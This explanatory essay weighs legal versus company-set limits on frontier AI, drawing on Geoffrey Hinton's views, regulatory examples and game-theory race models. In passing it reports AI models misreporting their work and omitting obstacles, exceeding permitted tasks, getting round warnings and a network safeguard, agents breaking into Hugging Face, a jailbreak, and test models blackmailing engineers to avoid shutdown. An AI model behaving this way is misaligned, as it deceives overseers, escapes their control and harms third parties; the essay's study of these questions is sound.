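# Should limits on AI be set for everyone by law or left to companies and developers?

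## Who sets the limits on AI now?

Limits on artificial intelligence cover what AI systems may do and when developers may train, use and release them. The companies that build the strongest systems set most of these limits themselves. Some scientists want governments to set them for everyone instead. The best known of these scientists is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI. The debate is mainly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

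On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a frontier model due out in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the company's reason, which was that the model fell short of its own bar for safety. In some of the company's tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. OpenAI designed the tests, set the pass mark and decided not to release the model, as is normal. Companies currently judge for themselves whether a product is ready, as Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* points out in its account of Hinton's views.

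The bar involved a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between a more persistent model and one that reliably stays within its instructions. Models sometimes give up when a task gets hard, a fault developers call laziness, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on it. Customers pay for persistence, but some of the risk falls on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call such harm to others an externality. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, suffered this kind of harm in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into parts of its systems.

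OpenAI deserves a good deal of credit here. It found the fault before the public did and gave up a launch planned for the following month. But an outsider can't easily tell how firm the bar was. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that the company released a cheaper related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, almost immediately. Sol tried to get round warnings in 23.5% of the relevant tests, against 64.4% for the previous Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI also made the judgement about whether 23.5% was low enough.

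Then, on 17 November, the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it follows its developer's intentions, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. This looks close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. But these results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so it may still be an improvement on the model OpenAI shelved.

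### Where a limit can apply

Before a model is released, engineers and the executives above them decide what limits to set on its training. On 20 September, Mint reports, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to learn offline got past a network safeguard and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed, according to Bloomberg, after the company cut the models off from the internet.

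Engineers who work closely with an AI system may not understand what they see. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. The paper also distinguishes technical control, which means that someone can stop the system, from institutional control, which means that an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it, and a company can have the first without the second.

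Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model before or without public release. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). At this stage the model has no outside customers who could complain or take their business elsewhere. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that development should be safe both inside the company and after launch. According to Rai, Jain also said the bar is particularly high for models that go to users. If so, a model can fail the test for release and still be acceptable for internal use. A law that covered only release would let the developer set the limits on internal use.

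Executives usually base release decisions on a company safety framework, a document in which the developer lists which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at the framework's "Critical" level for hacking can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra reached that level and OpenAI still released it, with stronger protections, so the threshold triggers safeguards but doesn't ban release.

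Companies may respond differently to similar risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its model work in August, days after its rival Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to carry on. Both may have been right about their own models, but neither company's decision bound the other.

Many more people have a say in how a model may be used once it has been released. OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Businesses that build on a model can add restrictions for their own products, and users choose what to ask of it. Developers have the least control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters they publish for anyone to run or alter. Users can try to train away restrictions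 they dislike in these models, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

Courts also set limits on how AI is used. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), the court allowed judges to consult the program but not to let it determine the sentence, and required that it come with written warnings about its limitations.

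Governments can also step in directly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026) explains that Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer worldwide. The order came three days after launch, and *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company called it disproportionate. The government gave few details of its reasons. Anthropic believed that the cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and said that a demonstration of it had exposed only minor, known software flaws. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, according to *US Govt Orders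 Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*. Shortly before the order, Anthropic had itself called for a global framework under which governments could temporarily pause very capable systems.

### From self-regulation to general rules

For any limit on AI, it helps to ask who writes it, who checks it and who can punish a breach. The last two questions follow a standard account of accountability that Rost takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Under that account, somebody must be able to observe the conduct, demand a justification for it before a competent body, and impose consequences.

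Under self-regulation, which is at one end of the scale, firms write, apply and judge their own limits, alone or as an industry. The GPT-6.1 decision is one example. Another is the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord is a voluntary commitment, meaning a firm's public promise that no authority can enforce. A firm that breaks its promise may lose customers, staff or reputation, but no official can make it comply. Rost calls commitments of this kind the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable existing systems.

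A developer can move some way along the scale by inviting an independent audit, a check of its claims by a body it doesn't control. An audit changes who checks the developer, but not who can punish it. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. They want every developer to name the person responsible for each decision, with a date, a measurable number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. By that standard, the September decision does fairly well on the date and the stop, but the press accounts of it don't include a passing score.

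Industry standards backed by law fall between limits set by law and limits left to companies. Specialists, many of them from the industry, write the technical requirements, and a legislature or regulator makes them compulsory. Electrical wiring in the United States works roughly like this. A private body, the National Fire Protection Association, writes the National Electrical Code. States and cities adopt it into law and local inspectors enforce it, so a builder who disagrees with it can't simply opt out.

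At the far end, a general rule binds every actor in its scope by law, whatever each would have chosen. A public body writes it, an authority checks compliance, and a regulator or court can impose penalties. The strictest version is pre-release approval, under which a developer may not release a model until an independent authority has accepted the evidence for its safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does something like this for medical devices that contain AI. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 of them, and it can order recalls or withdraw an authorisation. Rost rates its accountability as strong, although this is only one analyst's rating. Most of the devices are also narrow systems (76% are for radiology) that reviewers can still assess, so their record doesn't show that the same reviewers could do as well with a frontier model.

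General rules don't guarantee impartial decisions either, and agencies can make mistakes just as companies can. Regulators depend on industry for information and often for staff, which can lead to regulatory capture, where a regulator's decisions come to favour the interests of the firms it regulates.

The June order against Anthropic doesn't fit neatly on this scale. It had the force of law, so it was not self-regulation, but it named only one company's models and so didn't set a general limit. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the same capability remained on sale elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026, has a wider scope. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a report carried by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

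Arrangements can also move along the scale over time. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks and became binding by statute only later. Someone who defends voluntary commitments today might therefore see them as a first step toward law or as a permanent substitute for it.

### Three meanings of "across the board"

People who want universal limits on AI may mean limits for all developers, all uses or all countries. Evidence for one of these is often irrelevant to the others.

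A rule for all AI developers would treat OpenAI, a start-up and a university laboratory alike. In practice, lawmakers often limit the rule to developers of very large models by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The usual argument for binding all developers together is that they compete. As Rosenbacke and colleagues say, each company can slow down only itself, so a firm that pauses alone may fall behind without making the world any safer. If this is correct, it is a reason to bind the firms that are racing each other, but not to put a hospital's radiology software under the same rule.

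Anyone who wants to extend a limit to all uses of a model has to show that the model is dangerous whatever people do with it. Existing law mostly treats the danger as depending on the use. The FDA's rules cover every maker of a medical device but only medical devices, and *Loomis* concerns sentencing. The incident of 20 September is some evidence against organising all limits by use, because the model that reached the chatbot was still in training and had no users. A law about medicine, hiring or sentencing would not have applied to it. But very few AI systems could do what that model did, and the incident hardly shows that the rest need the same controls.

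Limits also differ in which countries they reach. A company's decision applies wherever the company sells, so when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, users in every country went without it. A national law can also affect users abroad if the developer is on that nation's soil, and the June order took two models away from customers worldwide. It would have been much harder for Washington to do the same to a developer in Beijing. The competition argument applies between states too, but a legislature can bind only rival firms at home, not rival governments. Someone can therefore consistently support a national law for every frontier developer while thinking a treaty hopeless. US drug approval, Hinton's favourite comparison, is general in only one of the three senses, because it binds all makers but covers one kind of product in one country.

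### Limits in force in autumn 2026

The table shows which limits had legal force. The dates for the European statutes come from the National Law Review (July 2026), and the date for the New York statute comes from Mondaq (April 2026). 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so the order against the company evidently no longer kept the Fable line off the market by then.

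| Limit | Where, and on whom | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's own models, worldwide | No; the company applies it to itself |
| White House accord | Six US technology companies | No; voluntary |
| Export-control order of June 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes when issued; a successor is now on the market |
| FDA device authorisation | US; makers of medical devices that contain AI | Yes, before sale |
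| *State v. Loomis* | Wisconsin; judges who use COMPAS | Yes |
| EU AI Act | European Union; many kinds of AI | In part; duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | New York; frontier developers | From 1 January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | US; AI companies | No; a bill when last reported, in August |

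## What has Geoffrey Hinton argued?

Geoffrey Hinton wants governments to set binding limits on AI, because he thinks competition and the profit motive stop companies from setting tight enough limits themselves. He also thinks there is a serious chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Most of the public debate has been about extinction, but much of what he says about companies doesn't depend on that risk.

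### How his position developed

Hinton spoke fairly well of Google when he left it in May 2023. He had seen the company as a "proper steward" of AI until Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and Google had to rush to keep up, according to Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. He told the Guardian that Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism. But he said the company was legally obliged to serve its shareholders, which is very different from serving everybody. Royle (2023) reported these remarks in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, along with his admission that he was "not a policy guy" and couldn't see a simple solution. His request at a technology conference in Toronto that year was only that developers "should be encouraged" to work hard to understand AI before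 it is smarter than people, according to Gulf Times' *Call for balance between making AI smarter and safer*.

By December 2024 he no longer thought encouragement was enough. He told BBC Radio 4 that the profit motive wouldn't make large companies develop AI safely, and that only government regulation could force them to do more safety research. Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations to Stop Technology From Wiping Out* adds that he doubted "the invisible hand" would keep people safe. The economist Adam Smith used the phrase for the way people who pursue their own gain can benefit society without meaning to, and the standard exception is externalities, which are effects on people outside a transaction.

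In April 2026 Hinton told a conference in Geneva that opponents of regulation who call it a brake on progress "want a very fast car with no steering wheel", as Malay Mail (2026) reported. He guessed that about 1% of the work on AI goes into making it safer. If regulation works like a steering wheel, it could change what companies work on without slowing them down much. But some of his later proposals would clearly slow development. In September he told The Times that governments should ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, as long as scientists have no consensus that it can be safe, according to Kommersant's *«Крестный отец» ИИ считает его способным уничтожить человечество*.

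In a June 2026 podcast, Hinton again raised companies' duty to shareholders, saying that the law requires companies to try to maximise profits but doesn't require them not to wipe out human beings (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility*). He concluded that big listed companies shouldn't be in charge of our future. He also complained that companies concentrate on making chatbots smarter when they should be working out how to make AI care about people, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design*.

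Hinton overstates the law here. Directors of American companies have wide discretion to spend money on safety, and courts rarely second-guess them. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. His point would be stronger if he based it on competition, because a company that spends heavily on safety may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't, even if the law allows the spending.

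In autumn 2026, Hinton began to describe the rule he wanted. He said on another podcast that a drug company can't release a new medicine until it has convinced the FDA, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. He called a similar test "the very least we should have for AI", according to Financial Express.

In a Guardian interview published on 13 October, Hinton was asked about President Trump's view that the AI industry can police itself. He replied that oil and asbestos companies would have liked to regulate themselves too, and asked whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on their own packets, as Common Dreams reported. In a second Guardian interview, on 3 November, he said that companies should have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it. Tom's Guide's *'We would have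 been better off never developing it'* quotes him as saying that the big technology companies want AI to be released first and lawsuits to come afterwards, as happened with thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects.

The tobacco comparison is a little unfair to the AI companies. OpenAI has published reports on its own failures and shelved a model it could have sold, and tobacco companies were not known for that kind of conduct. But the comparison does show the conflict of interest, because even an honest company has a reason to prefer a small warning about its product to a large one.

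### The argument in steps

Hinton makes his case a remark at a time, mostly in interviews. Put together, the remarks give roughly this argument:

1. AI companies answer to investors and compete with each other, so if left alone they will do less for safety than the public would want. (This is about incentives.)
2. Companies won't fix this voluntarily, so governments have to make them. (This is also about incentives.)
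3. Powerful AI could do very serious harm, possibly including human extinction, and nobody could undo the worst of it. (This is about the size of the risk.)
4. The maker of a product that could do such harm should have to satisfy an independent authority before releasing it. (This is a moral principle, which he takes from drug law.)
5. An independent authority could judge the evidence well enough to make the checks worth their cost. (This is about regulators.)

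Therefore, the law should require every company that builds powerful AI to obtain independent approval before release.

Hinton bases his claim that companies won't act voluntarily on their behaviour towards lawmakers. He told NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* that they say they want regulation but generally oppose any particular regulation someone suggests. The best test of this is how companies respond to specific bills, since a company can support a framework in general and still fight the bill that would create it. Anthropic's call in June for a framework under which governments could pause very capable systems therefore does not by itself disprove his claim.

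He has also become harsher about technology executives. In December 2025 he told CNN that he didn't really know what they were thinking, and that they might believe AI would do enough good to justify some deaths, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Crazy’ Tech Strategy*. By November 2026 he believed that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks and would "rather have the money". He can't know this, and his argument is better without it. If good people at Google had to hurry because of Bing, replacing the executives wouldn't solve the problem.

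The claim about regulators has the least support of the five. It relies mostly on the comparison with the FDA, whose record with medicines may not apply to frontier models.

A law that applied only at release would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which Hinton often mentions. The ban on developing superintelligence would apply inside companies, but nobody claims that the agents in July were superintelligent. Hinton and about 400 other scientists came closer to addressing this kind of attack when they signed a letter on 13 October to call for international standards on containing models that can hack, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026).

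Of the three meanings of "across the board", Hinton most clearly supports limits for all developers, or at least all companies that build powerful models. He rarely mentions university laboratories or lone programmers. He also wants limits to apply across borders. TRT Haber's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton* reports that in November he called for binding rules and international cooperation. He rejects the argument that the West must keep building stronger AI so that China doesn't overtake it, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*. His position on uses is more limited. Approval of a model would affect everything people do with it, but he hasn't asked for every piece of software that contains AI to need the same approval.

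### His qualifications

Financial Express notes that Hinton doesn't ask for all AI development to stop and that he expects major benefits from it. In November he told the Guardian that he was no doomer and that his gut feeling was that people are still in control. He also said in that interview that it might have been better never to develop AI. These remarks are consistent if he is unsure how things will turn out.

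They are harder to reconcile with his statement to CNN that it would be foolish to keep developing "these things" until people understand how to live with them. He may mean only machines smarter than people, in which case companies could keep developing today's systems while holding off on superintelligence. But they hope to reach superintelligence by improving today's systems, so a law would have to define where one ends and the other begins. In an interview with Channel 4 News, Hinton suggested allowing no move to recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build their own successors without human help) without strict rules. That line may also be unclear, since he says AI is already helping to improve AI.

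Hinton's best-known estimate is a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within about three decades. According to Financial Express, he acknowledges that this is a personal estimate and not the result of a detailed statistical analysis. The event he describes also varies between interviews. In July 2025 he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), and in December 2025 he gave a 10–20% chance of AI taking over the world. These events should not all have the same probability, because a catastrophe can leave most people alive and AI could presumably take over without killing everyone. The figures are probably best read as his way of saying that the risk is far too high to ignore. By September 2026 he was saying that the experts are guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins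 calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

### Jensen Huang's attack

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that developers use to train most leading AI models. In September 2026 he told the podcaster Ezra Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the extinction estimate was "not grounded on science". According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning that AI could* (2026), he added that a claim isn't scientific just because a scientist makes it. He also thought frightening people was harmful.

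Critics can fairly cite Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them, since radiologists are still at work. The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026) argues that he made this mistake because he knew about image recognition but not about the rest of a radiologist's job. On this view, his warnings about humanity's future also go beyond his expertise.

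This is a fair reason not to defer to Hinton, especially on how regulators or companies behave. But "all" is an exaggeration. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades, and they became the basis of modern AI. Even in radiology he was partly right, since most AI medical devices the FDA has authorised are for that field. He has also underestimated AI, saying in 2024 that it was developing much faster than he had expected. This record suggests that his forecasts are unreliable, but not that they always exaggerate what AI will do.

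Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific. He told the Guardian that you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. On CNN he added that nobody can calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before, and that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid development. That interest is real, but it doesn't make Huang wrong. The bus comparison also requires a known risk, and Hinton says nobody can calculate the risk from AI. He can fairly say that not knowing the risk is a reason to test before release.

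Three weeks after saying that he wasn't predicting anything specific, Hinton made a fairly specific prediction. He said in the November interview that something like Chernobyl would happen with AI later in 2026 or in 2027, such as widespread power cuts or a week without a working financial system, according to HK01's *諾奬得主AI教父警告：奧特曼與馬斯克等人只顧賺錢 罔顧AI風險*.

Huang has also made a prediction, putting the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Nvidia spune că sunt „0% șanse” ca Inteligența Artificială să cucerească*. This doesn't strictly contradict Hinton, whose estimate covers several decades. But if Hinton's number has no scientific basis, an exact zero seems to have none either.

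Hinton and Huang disagree less about policy than about their predictions. Dina (2026) reported in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang told Klein laboratories shouldn't ship models they can't control, and that he supported auditors. Huang wants governments to apply existing liability law before they write new laws. So under his system, the company decides whether a model is safe enough, auditors may check, and courts deal with any harm afterwards. Hinton wants an authority to decide before release. Both would keep an uncontrollable model off the market, but Huang's system depends on the company recognising that it has one.

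### Yann LeCun and the meaning of the incidents

Huang's financial interest is not a reason to dismiss other sceptics. Yann LeCun is much less worried than Hinton, with whom he and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Digital Watch reports that Hinton rejected LeCun's assessment in July 2025 and pointed to language models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. The models did this in test scenarios, which show that such behaviour is possible under certain conditions but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

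The attack on Hugging Face has led to a similar argument. Some people see it as an early sign of AI escaping control. Others say that the agents were following instructions and that alarmed observers are treating software as if it were human, according to the Bengali-language outlet Ajker Patrika. In their view, the attack was an engineering failure in which OpenAI gave capable software a goal without isolating it properly, and the remedy is better isolation.

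Hinton accepts part of this. He told the Guardian that when the agents wrote "oh my God" to each other, they didn't really mean it and were copying human language. But he thinks it would be foolish to dismiss the episode, because a few years ago people described rogue agents learning to communicate with each other as science fiction. He has also said that he believes today's AI is conscious, though he seldom stresses this because it puts people off his warnings about safety. None of the five premises depends on AI being conscious.

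The engineering view weakens the case for extinction risk. If better isolation would have stopped the agents, the attack is little evidence of whether people could control something far smarter. But the engineering view weakens the case for general rules much less, because most safety law, such as the wiring codes in American cities, deals with engineering failures.

### If the estimate is far too high

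If Hinton's figure is a thousand times too high, the chance of extinction is 0.01% instead of 10%, and the expected number of deaths in a population of about 8 billion falls from 800 million to 800,000. That would still justify a good deal of testing, but it would no longer be decisive, because delays can also lead to deaths. If approval held back a model that helped doctors or sped up medical research, the number of lives lost might be comparable. The case for requiring approval would then depend on how much of the risk it removes and how long it takes, and Hinton has given no estimate of either.

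Even if superintelligence posed no risk, Hinton's other concerns about AI would remain. He has said that most of the risks, and all of the short-term ones, come from people misusing AI. Chatbots could still harm vulnerable users, and he told CNN in 2025 that the very least governments could do is make companies test whether their chatbots encourage children to kill themselves. Mass unemployment also worries him, but a safety test would do little about it, and he blames that problem more on capitalism than on AI.

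If extinction isn't a risk, though, he can't argue that humanity gets no second chance. People can repair a hacked company or a failed bank, and courts can make somebody pay, so Huang's preference for liability looks more reasonable. But liability is not enough for every harm, because money doesn't undo a death or a birth defect, and drugs need approval even though they don't threaten the whole species. The case for requiring approval gets weaker as the estimated risk of extinction falls, and it probably fails for models that can't do much irreversible harm. Less burdensome duties, such as tests for known dangers, are much easier to defend.

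The premises about incentives don't change. They would apply equally to a company whose worst possible product was a chatbot that gave bad medical advice. Whether they are true depends on how companies behave when caution loses them business, which people can study without agreeing on the odds of extinction.

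## Can one careful company hold a limit alone?

Hinton's claim about incentives implies that one careful company can't keep a costly limit for long if its rivals drop theirs. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this is true.

### Two companies and one limit

Suppose companies A and B have each promised to test every model for three months before release. Either can drop the limit without telling the other. The numbers below are invented and represent how well each company does overall, counting profit, reputation and its own exposure to accidents.

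| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A drops the limit** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 6 by keeping it and 8 by dropping it. If B drops the limit, A gets 2 by keeping it and 3 by dropping it. So A does better by dropping the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and get 3, although both would have gotten 6 by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A's managers don't have to be reckless to end up there, because they may prefer a world in which everybody tests and still see that testing alone gives them the worst result in the table.

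A penalty can make keeping the limit the better choice whatever a company's rival does. The expected penalty is the chance that an authority detects a breach multiplied by the fine. Dropping the limit gains a company 2 if its rival keeps it and 1 if its rival drops it, so an expected penalty above 2 makes keeping the limit better in both cases. That requires a fine above 4 if the authority detects half of all breaches, or above 20 if it detects one in ten. If the expected penalty is only 1.5, a company does best by dropping the limit when its rival keeps it and keeping it when its rival drops it, so the likely result is that only one of them keeps the limit.

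The incentives change if a company that drops the limit alone gets 5 instead of the 8 in the original table, perhaps because customers distrust untested models. A now prefers to keep the limit if B keeps it (6 against 5), but still prefers to drop it if B does (3 against 2). This is an assurance game, in which both companies can keep the limit without the threat of a penalty. A only has to believe that B is more than 50% likely to keep it, and an inspector whom both companies trust could give A that confidence. More rivals make this harder. If one defector is enough to end the arrangement, and each of seven rivals is independently 90% likely to keep the limit, the chance that all seven do is only about 48%.

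Even in the prisoner's dilemma, companies may cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each company keeps the limit until the other drops it, then drops it permanently. A company that cheats gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in every later round. It gains nothing overall by cheating if it values each round at least 40% as much as the one before. If it can hide the cheating for two rounds, that threshold rises to about 63%, so secrecy makes cooperation harder even without fines.

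### Which game are AI developers in?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers as being in a prisoner's dilemma. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the payoffs. Managers could also mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma. Their companies would still race, because a company that expects its rivals to race will do the same.

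The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without any government. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* somewhere in between. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for ever. A firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β. The result depends on a number λ, which measures how dangerous an all-out race would be:

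- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own behaviour. Staying level with safety research for good is not.
- If λ is between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and racing no longer is.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with λ = 0.9, where both firms would prefer to pace. If its rival never slows down, a leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximising firm would still race.

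The low-risk case is more troubling than a prisoner's dilemma because both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Neither wants a slowdown, so trust and inspections wouldn't help. The model includes only the firms' own lost profits, so a disaster that killed strangers but left the firms in business wouldn't restrain them. This is the externality problem again, and a legal penalty can address it in a way that an agreement between the firms can't.

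*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a gloomier model, in which fear of coming second makes competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. One difference between the two papers is that Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up whenever they like, as OpenAI did when it stopped and restarted training in 2026. But if the first company to automate AI research gained a lead that nobody could ever close, the gloomier model would be the better guide. Similarly, in a third model, built for rival countries, the room for agreement shrinks as the winner's advantage grows, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

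Developers probably face different incentives for different limits. A company has its own reasons to stop an agent from deleting customers' files. Rivals can see each other's release dates, so a limit on those could work like an assurance game, in which each company prefers to keep the limit as long as the others do. Companies can't easily see how fast a rival is training its next model or how it uses that model internally. Limits on these activities are the hardest for one company to hold alone, because they put the company that keeps them at a disadvantage and are easy to drop in secret.

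### What happens with more than two companies

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds somebody else winning.

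If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

The teams gain nothing from the extra danger, because they all cut safety by the same amount and each still has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. A rule that made every team choose complete safety would remove the risk without changing those chances.

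One careful team can't do the same. If one of two teams chooses complete safety while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, but the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. With five teams, the careful team's chance falls from 20% to less than 1 in 15,000, and the risk stays close to 80%. So the model supports the competition argument strongly with many teams, and rather less with two.

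In this model, information makes things worse. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3. The risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67%. Fudenberg and Koh seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since they find that hidden progress makes pacing harder and recommend outside evaluators inside companies. But their firms can respond to what they see, whereas Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once. An evaluator who confirmed that a company was keeping a limit, without publishing how close it was to its rivals, might provide the benefit of disclosure without much of the harm.

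Armstrong and colleagues also find exceptions. For example, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The model's results also depend on who is harmed in a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) assumes that a disaster harms all the firms equally, while the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that only the unsafe developers bear the risk. The July attack fits neither assumption, since much of the damage fell on Hugging Face, which wasn't in the race. Companies would presumably take even less care than the teams in these models if the harm fell on others.

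### The weakest link

Even if a company is willing to pay for a limit, the limit may protect hardly anyone. If the company trains its model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, an attacker can try another model. If five comparable models each refused 90% of the time, independently of one another, an attacker who tried all five would get an answer about 41% of the time. If one of the five was an open-weight model without its safeguards, the attacker would get an answer every time. Anthropic made a similar point against the government's order in June.

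How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. In September 2026 SiliconANGLE reported Xiaomi's claim that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Artificial Analysis scored the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. The gap is real but not huge, and Axios reported in July that Chinese open-weight models were closing it. These scores don't convert neatly into months of lag, and an average across many tests is a poor measure of any one dangerous skill.

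A refusal by one company mostly just inconveniences an attacker if open models can already do the same task. If only the best closed models can do it, the refusal delays the attacker until open models catch up. That delay can be valuable if software companies use it to fix their flaws, but it may be short, because developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. Simon Willison notes on his weblog that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, while saying that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

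The weakest-link argument often supports general rules, but it also poses a problem for them. A law that covered only the big closed models would leave the same gap, and extending it to everyone would bring in a great many small developers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this objection to Anthropic's proposals in November. He said the fixed costs would suit large laboratories but not "the long tail of small custom models", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Safety advocates reply that small models which anyone can download and alter are part of the danger.

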